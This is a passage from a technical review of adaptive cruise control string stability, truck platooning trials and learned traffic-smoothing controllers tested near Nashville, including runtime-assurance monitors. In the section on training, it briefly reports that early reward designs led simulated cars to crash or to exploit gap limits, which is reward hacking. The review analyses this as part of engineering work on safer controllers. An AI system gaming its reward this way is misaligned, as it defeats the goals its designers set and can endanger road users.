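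Results from public roads are less precise than those from track tests because other traffic causes the disturbances, but they are closer to what owners experience. Knoop and colleagues drove seven cars with ACC and lane centring for almost 500 km on public roads. Cut-ins kept breaking up the group, and they found that strings of more than three or four cars became too unstable, with a risk of collision when speeds oscillated. In another road test, three ACC cars drove between two human-driven ones and worsened both stability and energy use. These results show that the instability isn't a product of artificial speed profiles.

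### The same cars with radio

Milanés and Shladover (2014) made the most direct comparison between ACC and CACC. They tested four cars equipped with both systems and found them string unstable with the production ACC and string stable with CACC. Because the cars were the same, differences in engines, brakes or weight can't explain the result.

However, some of the improvement may have come from differences in tuning rather than from the radio. The carmaker had designed the ACC for customers, while researchers had designed the CACC with string stability in mind.

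In a 2025 experiment by Wijnbergen and colleagues, one full-size vehicle followed another under three controllers that used different amounts of information about the leader. The controller that relied only on the follower's own radar was string stable at a time gap of 1.2 seconds, so radio is not essential at that gap. The follower had an unusually quick drivetrain, with a delay of 0.15 seconds and a lag of 0.067 seconds, and did all its braking with the electric motor. The tests covered only two vehicles, low speeds and moderate braking, so the result does not carry over directly to a motorway.

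Other recent CACC experiments add little evidence about production cars at speed. Dutta and colleagues used laboratory robots with a top speed of about 1 metre per second. Massow and colleagues used production cars, but only tested them pulling away from traffic lights. Their work illustrates the risk of relying on simulation. An earlier controller had worked well in simulated traffic, but on real cars with conventional drivetrains its spacing was off by up to 2 metres in extreme situations. The redesigned version kept the error below 20 centimetres while the cars were starting to move.

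### Cars tested since 2023

In November 2023, researchers from the Joint Research Centre drove three cars about 3,000 km in Germany. The cars had advanced Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while the driver supervises. *Stability Issues in Adaptive Cruise Control System and Traffic Implication* (Donà, Mattas and colleagues, 2024) reports that one of the cars never settled at a constant speed, even behind a leader driving at a steady speed. The driver noticed the speedometer drifting, and the team changed its plans to study the fault.

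The researchers isolated 40 stretches of steady following and fitted a sine wave to each. On average, the car's speed varied by 0.92 metres per second either side of the mean, with a period of 27 seconds, which is a failure of local stability. The oscillation is also worse for the traffic behind because it is slow, and ACC cars tend to amplify slow oscillations. When the researchers placed the car in the middle of their group, the car behind it could not damp the oscillation.

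Donà and colleagues then simulated longer strings behind such a car, using a range of gains and delays from earlier road tests. In a string of five, the oscillation raised the typical size of accelerations by 50 per cent but barely affected traffic flow. In a string of 20, the typical size more than doubled and flow fell by 1.5 per cent. They warn that the simulation may exaggerate the effect, since manufacturers probably program their cars to ignore very small speed changes. The oscillating car used only about 1 per cent more fuel, so its owner would have little reason to complain.

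Electric cars could improve string stability, since electric motors respond faster than engines. *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles* (Geffen, Shang and colleagues, 2026) compared electric and combustion cars in the OpenACC data. The electric cars drove more smoothly under ACC, kept shorter gaps and had over 85 per cent fewer critical safety events. But the comparison used 269 pairs with an electric follower and only 57 with a combustion one. The unstable 2015 car was electric, so a fast motor doesn't guarantee string stability if the software responds gently.

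The finding of string instability is well supported for cars tested up to about 2019. Korbmacher and colleagues extended this finding to current commercial systems in 2025, but most of the experiments they cite date from 2021 or earlier. *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics* still simulates commercial ACC with values from Gunter and colleagues' field data. The German test makes it unlikely that the industry has solved the problem, but it examined one car's failure to settle, not amplification across a range of new models. Software has changed since 2018, and a car on sale in 2026 could be better or worse than the seven in the table.

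### Why the cars amplify

Korbmacher and colleagues attribute the instability to manufacturers' preference for a comfortable ride. Slow sensing is another candidate, and the fitted values allow a rough check of how much each contributes. Adding a sensing delay of D seconds to the model changes the condition for damping slow oscillations to

k₁T(T − 2D) + 2k₂(T − D) ≥ 2

Without delay, the most favourable combination of published values scores 1.6, as before. The gains of all seven cars were therefore too low for string stability, even with perfect sensors. At a time gap of 2.2 seconds and with k₁ = 0.064, a car without delay would need a k₂ of about 0.38, but the highest fitted value was 0.293. With a one-second delay, it would need about 0.82.

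At short gaps, the delay D can be longer than the time gap T. Both terms on the left are then negative, and no positive gains can satisfy the condition. Car A had a fitted delay of about one second and a time gap of about 0.8 seconds at its shortest setting. According to this model, its maker could not have fixed that setting by retuning the gains and would have needed faster sensing or a longer gap.

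A strong gain passes radar noise on to the brakes, and passengers feel it as jerks. Filtering out the noise makes the ride smoother but adds delay. The recordings can't show why a manufacturer chose weak gains, so comfort is a plausible but undocumented reason.

Controllers can instead be designed to smooth traffic. In Stern and colleagues' ring-road experiment, one automated car among 21 vehicles damped the waves that human drivers had created and reduced fuel consumption by 39 per cent. A later 100-car experiment near Nashville tested a learned controller in real traffic.

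The lack of any legal requirement helps explain why cars still amplify disturbances. Researchers tested three ACC cars in 2003 and predicted that strings of them would overshoot substantially when the car ahead changed speed. All seven of the 2018 models were still string unstable. Donà and colleagues concluded from the oscillations in their test car that driver-assistance systems need regulation, as Ciuffo and colleagues had already argued.

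## Platooning trials: what was tested and what went wrong

Evidence about CACC in ordinary traffic comes largely from trials with trucks, which spend long hours on motorways and burn less fuel in another truck's slipstream. People often say that platooning failed, but the word can mean four different things:

- A safety event is a crash, a near miss or a manoeuvre that puts someone in danger.
- A breakdown of function is a lost radio link or a forced split. It can be harmless if the trucks open their gaps in time.
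- A shortfall in benefit means that the trucks platoon as designed but save less than expected.
- A commercial withdrawal is a company's decision to stop.

An approval authority must consider safety events and breakdowns that could cause them, while fuel savings are the buyer's concern. In the British trial, safety and fuel savings were linked because the main safety precaution also eliminated most of the savings.

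### Demonstrations on closed roads

In August 1997, the PATH programme ran eight Buick LeSabres as a platoon on a 12-kilometre stretch of Interstate 15 near San Diego. The cars followed magnets in the road surface and kept 6.5 metres apart at motorway speed. They had the lanes to themselves, so no other drivers could cut in. One team had equipped all eight cars, so the demonstration could not show whether cars from different makers would work together.

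The Grand Cooperative Driving Challenges, held near Helmond in the Netherlands, tested whether vehicles with independently developed controllers could form platoons with one another. Nine teams took part in 2011, and their vehicles had little in common except an agreed set of radio messages. The 2016 challenge, with ten teams, added group manoeuvres such as merging two platoons before a lane closure. Both were weekend competitions on a closed road, too short to show how often a platoon would break up in daily use or how much fuel it would save.

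Ricardo's *Heavy Vehicle Platoons on UK Roads* (2014), a feasibility study for the British government, concluded that a road trial was the only practical way to get that information.

### Three trials in traffic

In the German trial, EDDI, two MAN trucks carried real freight for the logistics company DB Schenker between Munich and Nuremberg in 2018. The following truck also steered itself. In Britain's HelmUK trial, drivers steered three DAF trucks on the M5 and M6 motorways. The EU project ENSEMBLE built seven trucks of different brands and tested them together in Spain in September 2021.

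The figures below come from Deutsche Bahn's *EDDI* (2019), National Highways' *HelmUK final report* (2022) and ENSEMBLE's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, a summary published on CORDIS, the EU's research database.

| Trial | Trucks and gap | Extent | Interventions and splits | Fuel saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDDI | 2 trucks, 15 to 21 m | 35,000 km | 0.5 driver overrides per 1,000 km; 4 planned splits per 145 km run | 3 to 4% for the follower, 1.3% for the leader |
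| HelmUK | 3 trucks, 0.8 s (19 m) | Over 19,000 km, including days without platooning | Split before 54 of 60 junctions; 4 incidents sent for higher review | 0.5% for the three trucks together |
| ENSEMBLE | 7 trucks, 1.5 s or more | Test tracks and public roads | Gap widens when a vehicle cuts in | None |

HelmUK's planners wanted a gap of 0.5 seconds, but DAF's tests showed that braking performance varied too much between trucks for that to be safe, so the planners settled on 0.8 seconds. This is the problem of unequal brakes from the earlier braking calculation. The trucks measured their axle loads and lengthened the gap when a heavier truck followed a lighter one, up to 1.4 seconds for a full truck behind an empty one. HelmUK avoided these longer gaps by always putting the heaviest truck in front. A haulier would have to load and order its trucks the same way to get the shortest gap.

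### What broke the platoons apart

Junctions caused most of the trouble in Britain. According to Deutsche Bahn, a platoon of three trucks is about 80 metres long, while three trucks at the legal spacing take up 155 metres. A driver joining the motorway beside the platoon has no safe gap to enter and may run out of slip road.

TRL, the research laboratory that led HelmUK, assessed all 60 junctions on the route, counting both directions, to decide where the trucks could stay in a platoon. It first calculated whether a merging driver would have to slow down too much, which in practice meant requiring 255 metres to merge. Fifteen junctions passed. TRL then considered sight lines, complicated layouts and whether drivers had somewhere to go if they couldn't merge, which left six junctions. The trucks had to split up before all the others. TRL rejected letting the truck drivers decide at each junction,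 because by the time they could judge the traffic it would usually be too late to open a gap.

ENSEMBLE had the same conflict at longer gaps. CORDIS reports that drivers entering a motorway merged into relatively long platoons at low speed, and advises against long platoons near entries. *Impact on Traffic Flow* (Ladino, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2022) simulated traffic and found that where traffic merges, platoons with smaller gaps improved road capacity less than those with larger gaps. This goes against the usual argument that shorter gaps fit more vehicles onto the road.

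Cut-ins away from junctions were less of a problem, causing less than one split per run on average in EDDI. Cars cut in more often when the trucks were 21 metres apart than at 15, and some drivers wanted an even shorter gap for that reason. But the trucks left Munich at 21:30 and started back at 01:30, when the motorway is quiet, so daytime traffic would probably have split the platoon more often.

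EDDI's permit limited where and when the trucks could platoon. The Bavarian authorities required them to split on gradients steeper than 4 per cent, at motorway interchanges, before roadworks and in dense traffic. Slopes are difficult because a heavy truck loses speed on a climb sooner than a light one with the same engine, and needs more braking on the way down. The permit also banned platooning on wet roads, which ruled out about a quarter of the planned operation even though the weather was unusually dry until November. On average, the trucks platooned for 73 of the 145 kilometres.

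Radio faults were surprisingly frequent. Deutsche Bahn reports two communication-related safety manoeuvres per run, or one every 37 kilometres in platoon (about every 27 minutes at 80 km/h). It also reports 98 per cent system availability, which is compatible with frequent faults because brief interruptions take up little driving time. Frequency matters more for approval, since each interruption could coincide with the leader braking.

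The fallback seems to have handled these interruptions well. Two interruptions per run is about 14 per 1,000 kilometres, but drivers overrode the system only 0.5 times per 1,000 kilometres, so the trucks must have dealt with most interruptions themselves. This is good evidence that such a fallback can work at night, on dry roads and with gaps of at least 15 metres. It is not evidence of how the fallback would handle losing the link during an emergency stop, which may never have happened in the trial.

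Before HelmUK reached the road, its platooning system failed to engage at the Millbrook test track. The high-speed track is almost a perfect circle, and the constant sideways movement made the trucks' radar report an error. TRL had to move the tests to another track. A laboratory that used only the circular track could have rejected a system that worked on motorways, so an approval procedure would need to specify the shape of the track as well as the manoeuvres.

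### What re-forming cost

Each split uses fuel. The following trucks slow down to open the gap, which saves a little fuel, and then have to accelerate to close it. In HelmUK's speed recordings, the second and third trucks slowed by 5 and 8 km/h before a junction and afterwards drove up to 2 km/h faster than cruising speed to catch up. National Highways calculates that a platoon then had to stay together for 100 to 120 seconds to save as much fuel as it had used to re-form.

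The platoon rarely had enough time between junctions to be of much benefit. Junctions on the route were 5.59 kilometres apart on average, close to the figure for all English motorways. Driving that distance at 53 miles per hour (85 km/h) takes just under four minutes, and the platoon spent part of that time opening and closing gaps. More than half of the periods in platoon lasted less than two minutes, so many of them barely made up for what was lost in opening and closing the gaps.

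EDDI's route required fewer splits, with four planned in 145 kilometres compared with about 27 in HelmUK's 175 kilometres each way. Deutsche Bahn estimates that each split or safety manoeuvre uses about 0.1 litres of extra fuel. For a truck that burns 30 litres per 100 kilometres, a saving of 3 to 4 per cent is 1.3 to 1.7 litres per run, and six interruptions would use up 0.6 litres. The measured saving already accounts for that loss, so it would have been noticeably larger without the interruptions.

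### How much fuel platooning saved

HelmUK's data show how easily a trial can overstate the fuel saved by platooning. Over the full route, the trucks used 1.6 per cent less fuel on platooning days than on other days. On the M6 they used 4.2 per cent less, but they spent only 13.6 per cent of their time there in platoon, and all three saved about the same amount. A slipstream should help the followers much more than the leader. The M6 saving probably came from differences in traffic, which was slower there on the days without platooning.

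National Highways therefore relies on the results from the M5, where the platoon saved 0.5 per cent of its fuel overall. The lead truck used slightly more fuel than before, while the second saved 0.8 per cent and the third 1.1 per cent. The overall saving was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and an interim check found that confirming such a small difference would have taken thousands of journeys.

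The same trucks saved much more fuel, 4.1 per cent, during steady platooning. With the difficult junctions removed from the M5 data, a statistical model estimated the saving at 2.5 per cent. National Highways names junctions as the main reason for the shortfall. The safety case required the trucks to split there, so they could seldom stay in the slipstream.

EDDI's larger savings are not directly comparable with HelmUK's. HelmUK compared platooning with three trucks following each other on ACC, typically 1.6 seconds apart. At that distance they already save 2.9 per cent compared with driving alone, so platooning could add less. EDDI compared platooning with an identical truck whose satellite-guided cruise control used slopes to coast. The platooning trucks couldn't use this feature at their fixed speed of 80 km/h, which put them at a disadvantage. National Highways also quotes test-track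 savings of up to 16 per cent for a follower from an earlier EU project, but those came from driving at very short gaps without interruptions.

ENSEMBLE's trucks saved no fuel because they kept a gap of at least 1.5 seconds, about what trucks on the road already do. They also drove slowly. Ladino and colleagues found that when the platoon was travelling at about 70 km/h, around 75 per cent of cars and 60 per cent of trucks overtook it. They compare the platoon to a moving bottleneck. A higher speed would probably have reduced the overtaking.

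### What the trials could show about safety

HelmUK concluded that platooning is at least as safe as ACC if the risks at junctions are controlled. The evidence is strongest for how well the trucks held their gaps. They were never less than 0.8 seconds apart in platoon, whereas the drivers sometimes followed more closely than that on ordinary days. Earlier TRL research on the M1 found that about 7 per cent of heavy trucks drove less than a second behind the vehicle ahead, with no radio link to protect them.

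The HelmUK trial is much weaker evidence about crashes. The United States has roughly one road death for every 80 million vehicle miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system is no worse than that, a fleet would have to drive about 240 million miles without a death. HelmUK covered a little over 12,000 miles. About half of the 28 days used for the main analysis were platooning days, and the trucks spent 36.8 per cent of their driving time on those days in platoon, which comes to only about 1,100 miles. EDDI covered 35,000 kilometres, which is still thousands of times too few.

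HelmUK therefore used indirect measures of danger, such as harsh braking and the time left before a collision if nobody reacted. Reviewers also checked video of more than 4,000 events. These checks uncovered a fault in the trucks' cooperative emergency braking, which acts on radio messages and a separate radar. It sometimes activated for no clear reason, mostly during lane changes. In two cases it braked hard enough to increase the risk that a vehicle behind would run into the platoon. These count as safety events even though no crash followed. TRL had paused the trial once, early on, to review such activations.

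Other dangers hardly arose in the road trial. Track tests showed that the trucks did not reliably detect motorcycles cutting in, so TRL made the drivers responsible for responding. Reviewers found no motorcycle incidents in the road data, but the detection problem remains unsolved, and a larger fleet would encounter motorcycles sooner or later. HelmUK also found no added risk at six junctions, but it had chosen them for being safe, and two or more trucks were in platoon for only about half the time they spent passing through.

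HelmUK's drivers were not typical. The trial had planned to use drivers from the haulier DHL, but their training was never completed, so five specialists who drove prototypes for DAF took their place. Such drivers know what a prototype may do wrong and are likely to intervene earlier than someone who trusts it. EDDI used ten ordinary professional drivers, so its low rate of overrides is better evidence about normal use.

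EDDI also found that in a quarter of the runs, drivers kept less than the legal gap of 50 metres after the platoon had ended, for an average of 12 minutes. They had grown used to following closely, but no longer had the radio link that made it safe. A test of the vehicle alone would miss this risk, because the system had worked correctly and switched off.

*Cooperative Truck Platooning on Canadian Public Roads during a Winter Season* (2023) describes a smaller trial of two trucks between Calgary and Edmonton in January 2022. It adds little about short gaps because the trucks drove 3 to 5 seconds apart, which gives a driver time to react without a radio link between the trucks.

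National Highways doesn't see a strict need for type approval of platooning systems if manufacturers follow their own thorough safety procedures, but it suggests that approval rules could set a minimum level of performance and require trucks to widen their gaps automatically before junctions. The case for such rules is stronger than National Highways cautiously implies, because HelmUK's safety depended on chosen junctions, expert drivers and a daily review of the data. A truck on general sale would have none of these unless someone required them.

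### Daimler and Peloton

In January 2019, before HelmUK's trucks went on the road, Daimler announced that it would finish its current platooning trials but start no new ones. Supply Chain Dive quotes the company as finding "no business case" for platoons of new, highly aerodynamic trucks, at least on long American routes. Fuel savings had been disappointing even in perfect conditions. According to SAE International's *Platooning still promising for trucking* (2022), they shrank further when a platoon became disconnected and the trucks had to accelerate to reconnect.

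Martin Daum, the head of Daimler's truck business, also argued that the savings didn't justify the cost of the equipment. Park (2019) reported in *Daimler Nixes Platooning, Focuses on Automation* that the company chose to concentrate on automated driving instead. In *Daimler to pull plug on truck platooning*, Shiers (2019) quotes Daum as saying that platoons save considerable fuel "in an ideal world, but not in real world traffic". The reasons Daimler gave for withdrawing were commercial and did not concern safety. Its trucks still took part in ENSEMBLE's tests until September 2021, according to the test calendar in Hoedemaeker's *ENabling SafE Multi-Brand Platooning for Europe*.

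Peloton Technology, a Californian company that sold a platooning system for pairs of trucks, disagreed with Daimler. Its chief executive, Josh Switkes, told Heavy Duty Trucking (*Peloton CEO*, 2019) that fuel savings on public roads were better than expected. In CCJ's *Don't count truck platooning out just yet*, he also claimed high utilization and "a perfect safety record". Peloton's customers may have had longer uninterrupted runs than HelmUK's trucks. The safety record is weak evidence unless we know how far the trucks drove.

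Later in 2019 Peloton turned to a system in which the second truck needed no driver. IEEE Spectrum's *One Driver Steers Two Trucks With Peloton’s Autonomous Follow System* describes this version, which was then running on closed tracks. The company ceased operations in 2021. A start-up can close because customers are slow to buy or investors prefer a rival technology, so the closure alone does not show that Peloton's claims about fuel were wrong.

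HelmUK's interviews with hauliers suggest why customers were hard to find. Operators with large fleets would invest only if they could save at least 2 per cent, and they worried about rearranging departures so that trucks could meet. The lead truck gains almost nothing, so a haulier has little reason to lead a competitor's truck unless the competitor pays. National Highways thinks a payment scheme would be too complicated for the sums involved.

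### From platoons to single driverless trucks

Removing a driver saves much more money than driving in a slipstream. ENSEMBLE's economic analysis, as CORDIS summarises it, found a direct business case for fleet owners only if the following trucks had no drivers. A government-backed project in Japan had already tried this on a public road in February 2021. It ran three trucks on the Shin-Tomei expressway at 80 km/h, about 9 metres (0.4 seconds) apart, with nobody in the driver's seat of the second and third. The run covered about 15 kilometres, which was enough to show that the technology worked but too short to show how often it would fail.

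Removing the follower's driver also removes the last fallback, a human who can take over. If the radio link fails or a car cuts in, the second truck has to stop safely or continue alone, and ENSEMBLE's design for driverless followers requires each truck to detect obstacles and avoid collisions itself. A truck that can do this reliably in all traffic is close to being able to drive without a leader, in which case it would not need a partner with a matching timetable or a radio link to hold its gap.

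Developers have largely drawn that conclusion and turned to single trucks. Aurora, an American company, began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in spring 2025, but within weeks it put an observer back in the cab at the request of the truck's manufacturer. Kodiak, another American developer, was by then running driverless trucks on private oilfield roads in Texas. Japan has also turned to single trucks, and in March 2025 it began reserving a lane at night for automated vehicles on part of the Shin-Tomei Expressway.

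Platooning continues on a smaller scale. Ohio and Indiana put a pair of linked trucks into freight service on Interstate 70 in 2025, with a driver in each truck. In 2026, researchers are still publishing controllers and stability proofs for platoons, and ISO is amending its CACC standard.

A single driverless truck avoids the dangers of a 15-metre gap, but it still has to follow other traffic. If its controller responds as weakly as the ACC systems in the previous section, it will amplify disturbances in the same way.

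## Learned cruise controllers on the road and the limits placed around them

Carmakers seem to tune production adaptive cruise control for the comfort of the people in the car. With reinforcement learning, engineers can train a controller towards a different aim, such as saving fuel for the 24 cars behind, without writing a formula that achieves it. They then need a way to keep the controller within safe limits. In the largest road test of this approach, near Nashville, Tennessee, in November 2022, the trained network could change only the settings that a driver can change.

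### How the training works

*Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues, 2024) describes a controller trained for the same road, Interstate 24 (I-24). The simulator has a single lane, and its front car replays speeds recorded in a real car on I-24. The car with the learned controller comes next, followed by 24 cars with simulated human drivers. The human drivers are simulated with the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for how people follow other cars, with parameters that make them amplify disturbances at speeds below 18 metres per second (65 km/h).

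At each step, the network receives the car's speed, the leader's speed and the gap between them. It also receives the car's speeds over the last half-second, two limits on the gap, and target speeds for the road ahead. It outputs an acceleration between −3 and 1.5 metres per second squared. The network has four layers of 64 units and roughly 13,000 adjustable numbers, whereas the ACC law in the earlier sections had two gains.

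The simulator then moves all the cars and calculates a score, the reward. Slightly simplified, it is

reward = −0.06 · (average fuel use of the 25 cars) − 0.02 · (acceleration)² − 0.6 · (1 if the gap is outside its limits) − 0.005 · (time gap)

The training algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, runs many 50-second stretches of driving. It adjusts the network in small steps, making actions that led to a better total than expected more likely. Training took about six hours on 90 processors and used only four recordings, all with stop-and-go waves. Lichtlé and colleagues tested the trained network on six other recordings.

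This reward has no collision term, so the penalty for a gap outside its limits serves as a substitute. At 0.6, that penalty is larger than the 0.18 penalty for the hardest braking. These weights are therefore part of the safety specification, although the researchers chose them by testing which combinations trained well.

*Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) lists five early versions of the reward, some of which led to unwanted driving. The first penalised only the car's own fuel use and acceleration, and the simulated cars crashed to avoid further penalties, presumably because a crash ended the run. The second added a bonus for every step and a penalty for gaps outside the limits, but the crashes continued. They stopped with the third version, which counted the fuel use of the whole group and covered a longer time horizon. The car then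 stayed at the largest gap allowed, so the fourth version penalised long gaps. The team could correct these faults because they appeared in ordinary simulated driving, but a fault that appears only in rare traffic could remain after the same process.

### From a ring road to Interstate 24

The Nashville test grew out of the ring-road experiments mentioned earlier, in which the one automated car had a hand-written controller. *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017) reports that the spread of speeds fell by 50 to 81 per cent across three experiments. Traffic flow rose by 14 and 10 per cent in two of them and fell by 2.5 per cent in the third. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) adds that heavy braking fell by 98 per cent. But the ring had only one lane, so nobody could overtake the automated car or cut in front of it.

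Several of the researchers then formed the CIRCLES consortium, with Nissan, General Motors and Toyota taking part, to try the idea in real traffic. They first drove four cars with learned controllers on I-24 and, in simulation, estimated energy savings of about 11 per cent. The main test ran during the morning rush hour from 14 to 18 November 2022.

*Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system with two layers. A server calculated target speeds for each part of the road and sent them to the cars over the mobile network. It used reports from the test cars, which arrived almost at once, and commercial traffic data, which arrived about three minutes late and sometimes ten. The commercial data gave one average speed across all lanes for each stretch of roughly half a mile (800 metres). Stop-and-go waves typically move backwards at 15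 to 20 km/h, so a wave travels about the length of one stretch in three minutes. The server used software to correct for the delay.

The cars did not communicate with one another, so a follower could not copy its leader's braking the way followers do in the CACC designs described so far. The system was closer to the type of CACC in ISO's standard that receives a recommended speed and gap from the roadside.

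The fleet contained Nissan Rogues, Cadillac XT5s and Toyota RAV4s. The researchers could command acceleration directly only on the Toyotas. The learned controller ran on the Nissans, where it could change only the two ACC settings available to a driver, the maximum speed and the time gap (about 1.2, 1.5 or 2.0 seconds). It used one network below 60 mph (97 km/h) and another above.

Jang and colleagues removed the distance to the leader from the networks' inputs to suit as many cars as possible. In its place, the networks received only a signal showing whether a vehicle was within about 80 metres. The Nissan's own ACC still measured the distance and followed the leader.

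Ordinary code also limited the speed setting. It could be at most 15 mph below or 5 mph above the car's average speed over the last second, and always had to lie between 20 and 73 mph. The team added the limits around the current speed after drivers commented on the ride. These limits changed with the car's speed, so a faulty network could still have slowed it in stages to 20 mph on an open motorway. The ACC would have prevented the car from hitting the one in front, but these limits did not protect it from traffic behind.

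### A week of software faults

Jang and colleagues recorded more trouble with the surrounding software than with the networks in their daily log. On Monday, five cars ran the learned controller while more than 80 ran ordinary ACC. The ACC responded late to commands, the server's target speeds didn't arrive, and the speed setting jumped to 59 mph when a car was stopped. The team added new limits the next day, and under the final rule a stationary car's setting is 20 mph.

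The controller was supposed to run only when the car was heading towards Nashville, but the code that checked the direction of travel made mistakes in standing traffic because of small errors in the satellite position. On Wednesday, a corrected version still classified some eastbound stretches as westbound, and the server went offline for about ten minutes. On Thursday, the server responded slowly or not at all. The log lists no problems for Friday, the only day with 100 Nissans running the learned controller.

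Fewer than 100 cars were influencing traffic at once. *Enabling Mixed Autonomy Traffic Control* (Nice, Bunting and colleagues, 2023) reports that at most 58 were under active control towards Nashville at any one time, and that the fleet drove 22,752 miles (36,616 km) during the week. On Friday the test cars made up 2.0 to 2.7 per cent of the traffic.

Nice and colleagues also report that tens of software versions ran on the road during those five days, 19 of them on ten or more cars. The modular design let the team choose a controller using results less than 24 hours old. This is sensible for an experiment with trained drivers, but under the vehicle rules described earlier, each retrained network would need new validation before sale.

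### What the simulation predicted

Jang and colleagues simulated three kinds of traffic in which 4 per cent of the cars had the controller. The table gives their results with one of the two speed-planning methods that the team later combined.

| Traffic | Fuel economy, no controller | Fuel economy, deployed controller | Speed, no controller | Speed, deployed controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | 33.61 mpg | 34.62 mpg | 11.6 mph | 12.7 mph |
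| Shockwave | 37.92 mpg | 45.96 mpg | 40.1 mph | 39.3 mph |
| Free flow | 36.85 mpg | 36.84 mpg | 71.9 mph | 72.1 mph |

In the shockwave case, the cars travelled 21 per cent further on each gallon, using 17.5 per cent less fuel per mile. The other planning method raised fuel economy to 49.22 mpg. The gain was only 3 per cent in the bottleneck and 9 per cent in a separate congested scenario. A single figure for the controller would therefore mean little without a description of the traffic.

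In free flow, the low-speed network on its own also reached 49.22 mpg, but it did so by slowing traffic from 72 to 52 mph. Above 60 mph, Jang and colleagues therefore chose to use the other network, which kept up with traffic but saved no fuel.

These gains also depend on the simulated human drivers, who amplify disturbances by design. If real drivers amplify them less, there is less fuel to save. Controlled vehicles also made up a much smaller share of traffic on the road than the 4 per cent simulated.

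### What the cameras recorded

The test took place on a 4.2-mile (6.8 km) stretch of I-24, where 276 cameras recorded about 600,000 vehicle trajectories each morning. Even with this data, Jang and colleagues could not calculate how much fuel the controller saved, because they could not know how traffic would have behaved without it. They considered traffic too different from day to day for a simple comparison.

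Instead, they compared vehicles at different distances behind the nearest active test car, using data from Wednesday to Friday. Vehicles close behind a test car varied less in speed and burned fuel at a lower rate. Jang and colleagues also measured the spread of speeds and accelerations in slower traffic on Friday, which was 10.23 within 300 metres of a test car and 14.40 between 300 and 600 metres. This measure is proportional to the square of the area covered by the data, so that area was about 16 per cent smaller near the test cars.

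Successful smoothing would produce this pattern, but there are other possible explanations. Traffic close behind the test cars was also slower on average, and slower cars tend to burn less fuel per second even if they use as much per mile. Drivers chose when to engage the controller, so the places with an active test car were not a random sample of the road. Jang and colleagues call their findings preliminary and say further analysis could change them. Their histograms show a smaller spread of speeds on Friday than on Monday or Tuesday, but they had warned against this kind of comparison between days, and Tuesday's weather was bad.

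A hand-written controller produced clearer evidence during the same week. In *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023) followed one Toyota through a stop-and-go wave. Speed variance was 52 per cent lower among vehicles up to 400 metres behind it than among those ahead. The waves reappeared after about 600 metres, and over 1,400 metres the variance behind was slightly higher than ahead. The size of the effect is uncertain because this was one car and one wave, but the result shows that smoothing traffic doesn't necessarily require a learned controller.

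The abstract of *CIRCLES*, the project's final report to the US Department of Energy, likewise gives no measured fuel saving. Researchers were still estimating the possible benefit in 2026, when *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* used more than 500,000 trajectories based on I-24 camera data to study how much smoothing could reduce emissions.

### Commanding acceleration directly

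Lichtlé and colleagues describe a controller that commands the car's acceleration directly instead of going through its ACC. Two fixed rules can override it. In simulation, it cut fuel use by more than 15 per cent in traffic with many waves, but it did not run in the November test.

One rule prevents the car from following too closely. It uses the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing, but adjusts the calculation for safety:

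adjusted closing speed = (34/30) · v + 1 − leader's speed

If the gap divided by the adjusted closing speed falls below 6 seconds, the car brakes at 3 metres per second squared, whatever the network's output. For example, a car travelling at 30 metres per second behind a leader at the same speed starts braking when the gap falls to 30 metres. Without the adjustment, two cars at equal speeds would never trigger the rule, even if they were one metre apart.

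The other rule makes the car accelerate at 1.5 metres per second squared if the gap exceeds both 120 metres and six seconds of travel. Without a limit like this, the network could minimise fuel use by stopping. The reward penalises the network whenever either rule applies, so training discourages it from relying on them.

### The argument for runtime assurance

Runtime assurance is an arrangement in which a simple, trusted monitor overrides a complex controller when it nears a set limit. Aviation has a standard for it. Its appeal for certification is that an assessor could approve the whole system without understanding the 13,000 numbers in the network. The argument needs five premises:

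- The limit covers every kind of harm that matters.
- The monitor measures correctly, and in time, whether the vehicle is near the limit.
- The backup controller always gets control when the monitor calls for it.
- From any state at the limit, the backup can keep the vehicle safe, whatever other road users can reasonably be expected to do.
- The monitor and the backup are simple enough to verify.

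If all five premises are true, the vehicle is safe whatever the network outputs. The logic is sound, and an assessor can check the monitor and backup because in this case they are a few lines of arithmetic. The other premises are harder to satisfy.

The backup override that Lichtlé and colleagues simulated is too weak for an emergency stop. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, 30 metres apart, when the leader brakes at 6 metres per second squared. The override immediately brakes the follower at 3 metres per second squared, but the follower needs 150 metres to stop and the leader only 75. The follower hits the leader after 4.5 seconds, at a closing speed of 13 metres per second (48 km/h). From that gap, the override prevents a collision only if the leader brakes no harder than 3.75 metres per second squared. Jang and colleagues describe the override rule as a soft constraint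 for training and note that a real car has other safety systems. An assessor would have to include those systems in the safety argument.

Hayat and colleagues' hand-written controller has a better limit. It calculates the highest safe speed from the gap and both cars' maximum braking:

safe speed = √(2b · (gap − s₀ + (leader's speed)² / (2b₁)))

Here b and b₁ are the follower's and leader's maximum braking, and s₀ is a safety distance. This is the braking calculation from the section on radio loss, solved for speed and without a reaction delay. In the example above, it would require a gap of 75 metres plus s₀, rather than 30 metres. The proof that it prevents collisions assumes the car starts in a safe state and nobody makes an unsafe lane change.

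The limit also depends on the measured gap, and the Toyota's front sensor lost the car ahead several times during the test. The software then kept using the last measured gap but gradually increased it, so that the car wouldn't fall too far behind traffic. This raised the calculated safe speed while the car wasn't measuring the gap. A monitor that shares a sensor with the controller can fail at the same moment, so the safety argument needs either a separate sensor or a cautious response to a missing signal.

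The backup may also be a person. A close cut-in or very strong braking by the leader could switch off both the Toyota's ordinary ACC and the experimental controller, leaving the driver in control at the most difficult moment. During the test, a researcher in the passenger seat monitored the system, but an ordinary owner would have no such help.

In the Nissans, the ACC was instead always in control, and the network could only choose among settings that the maker already offered. This avoids having to decide when to override the network, but it depends on the ACC being safe under any sequence of settings. A driver may change the settings a few times in a journey, while a network can change them continually, and the manufacturer may never have tested continual changes.

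### When the override disturbs the cars behind

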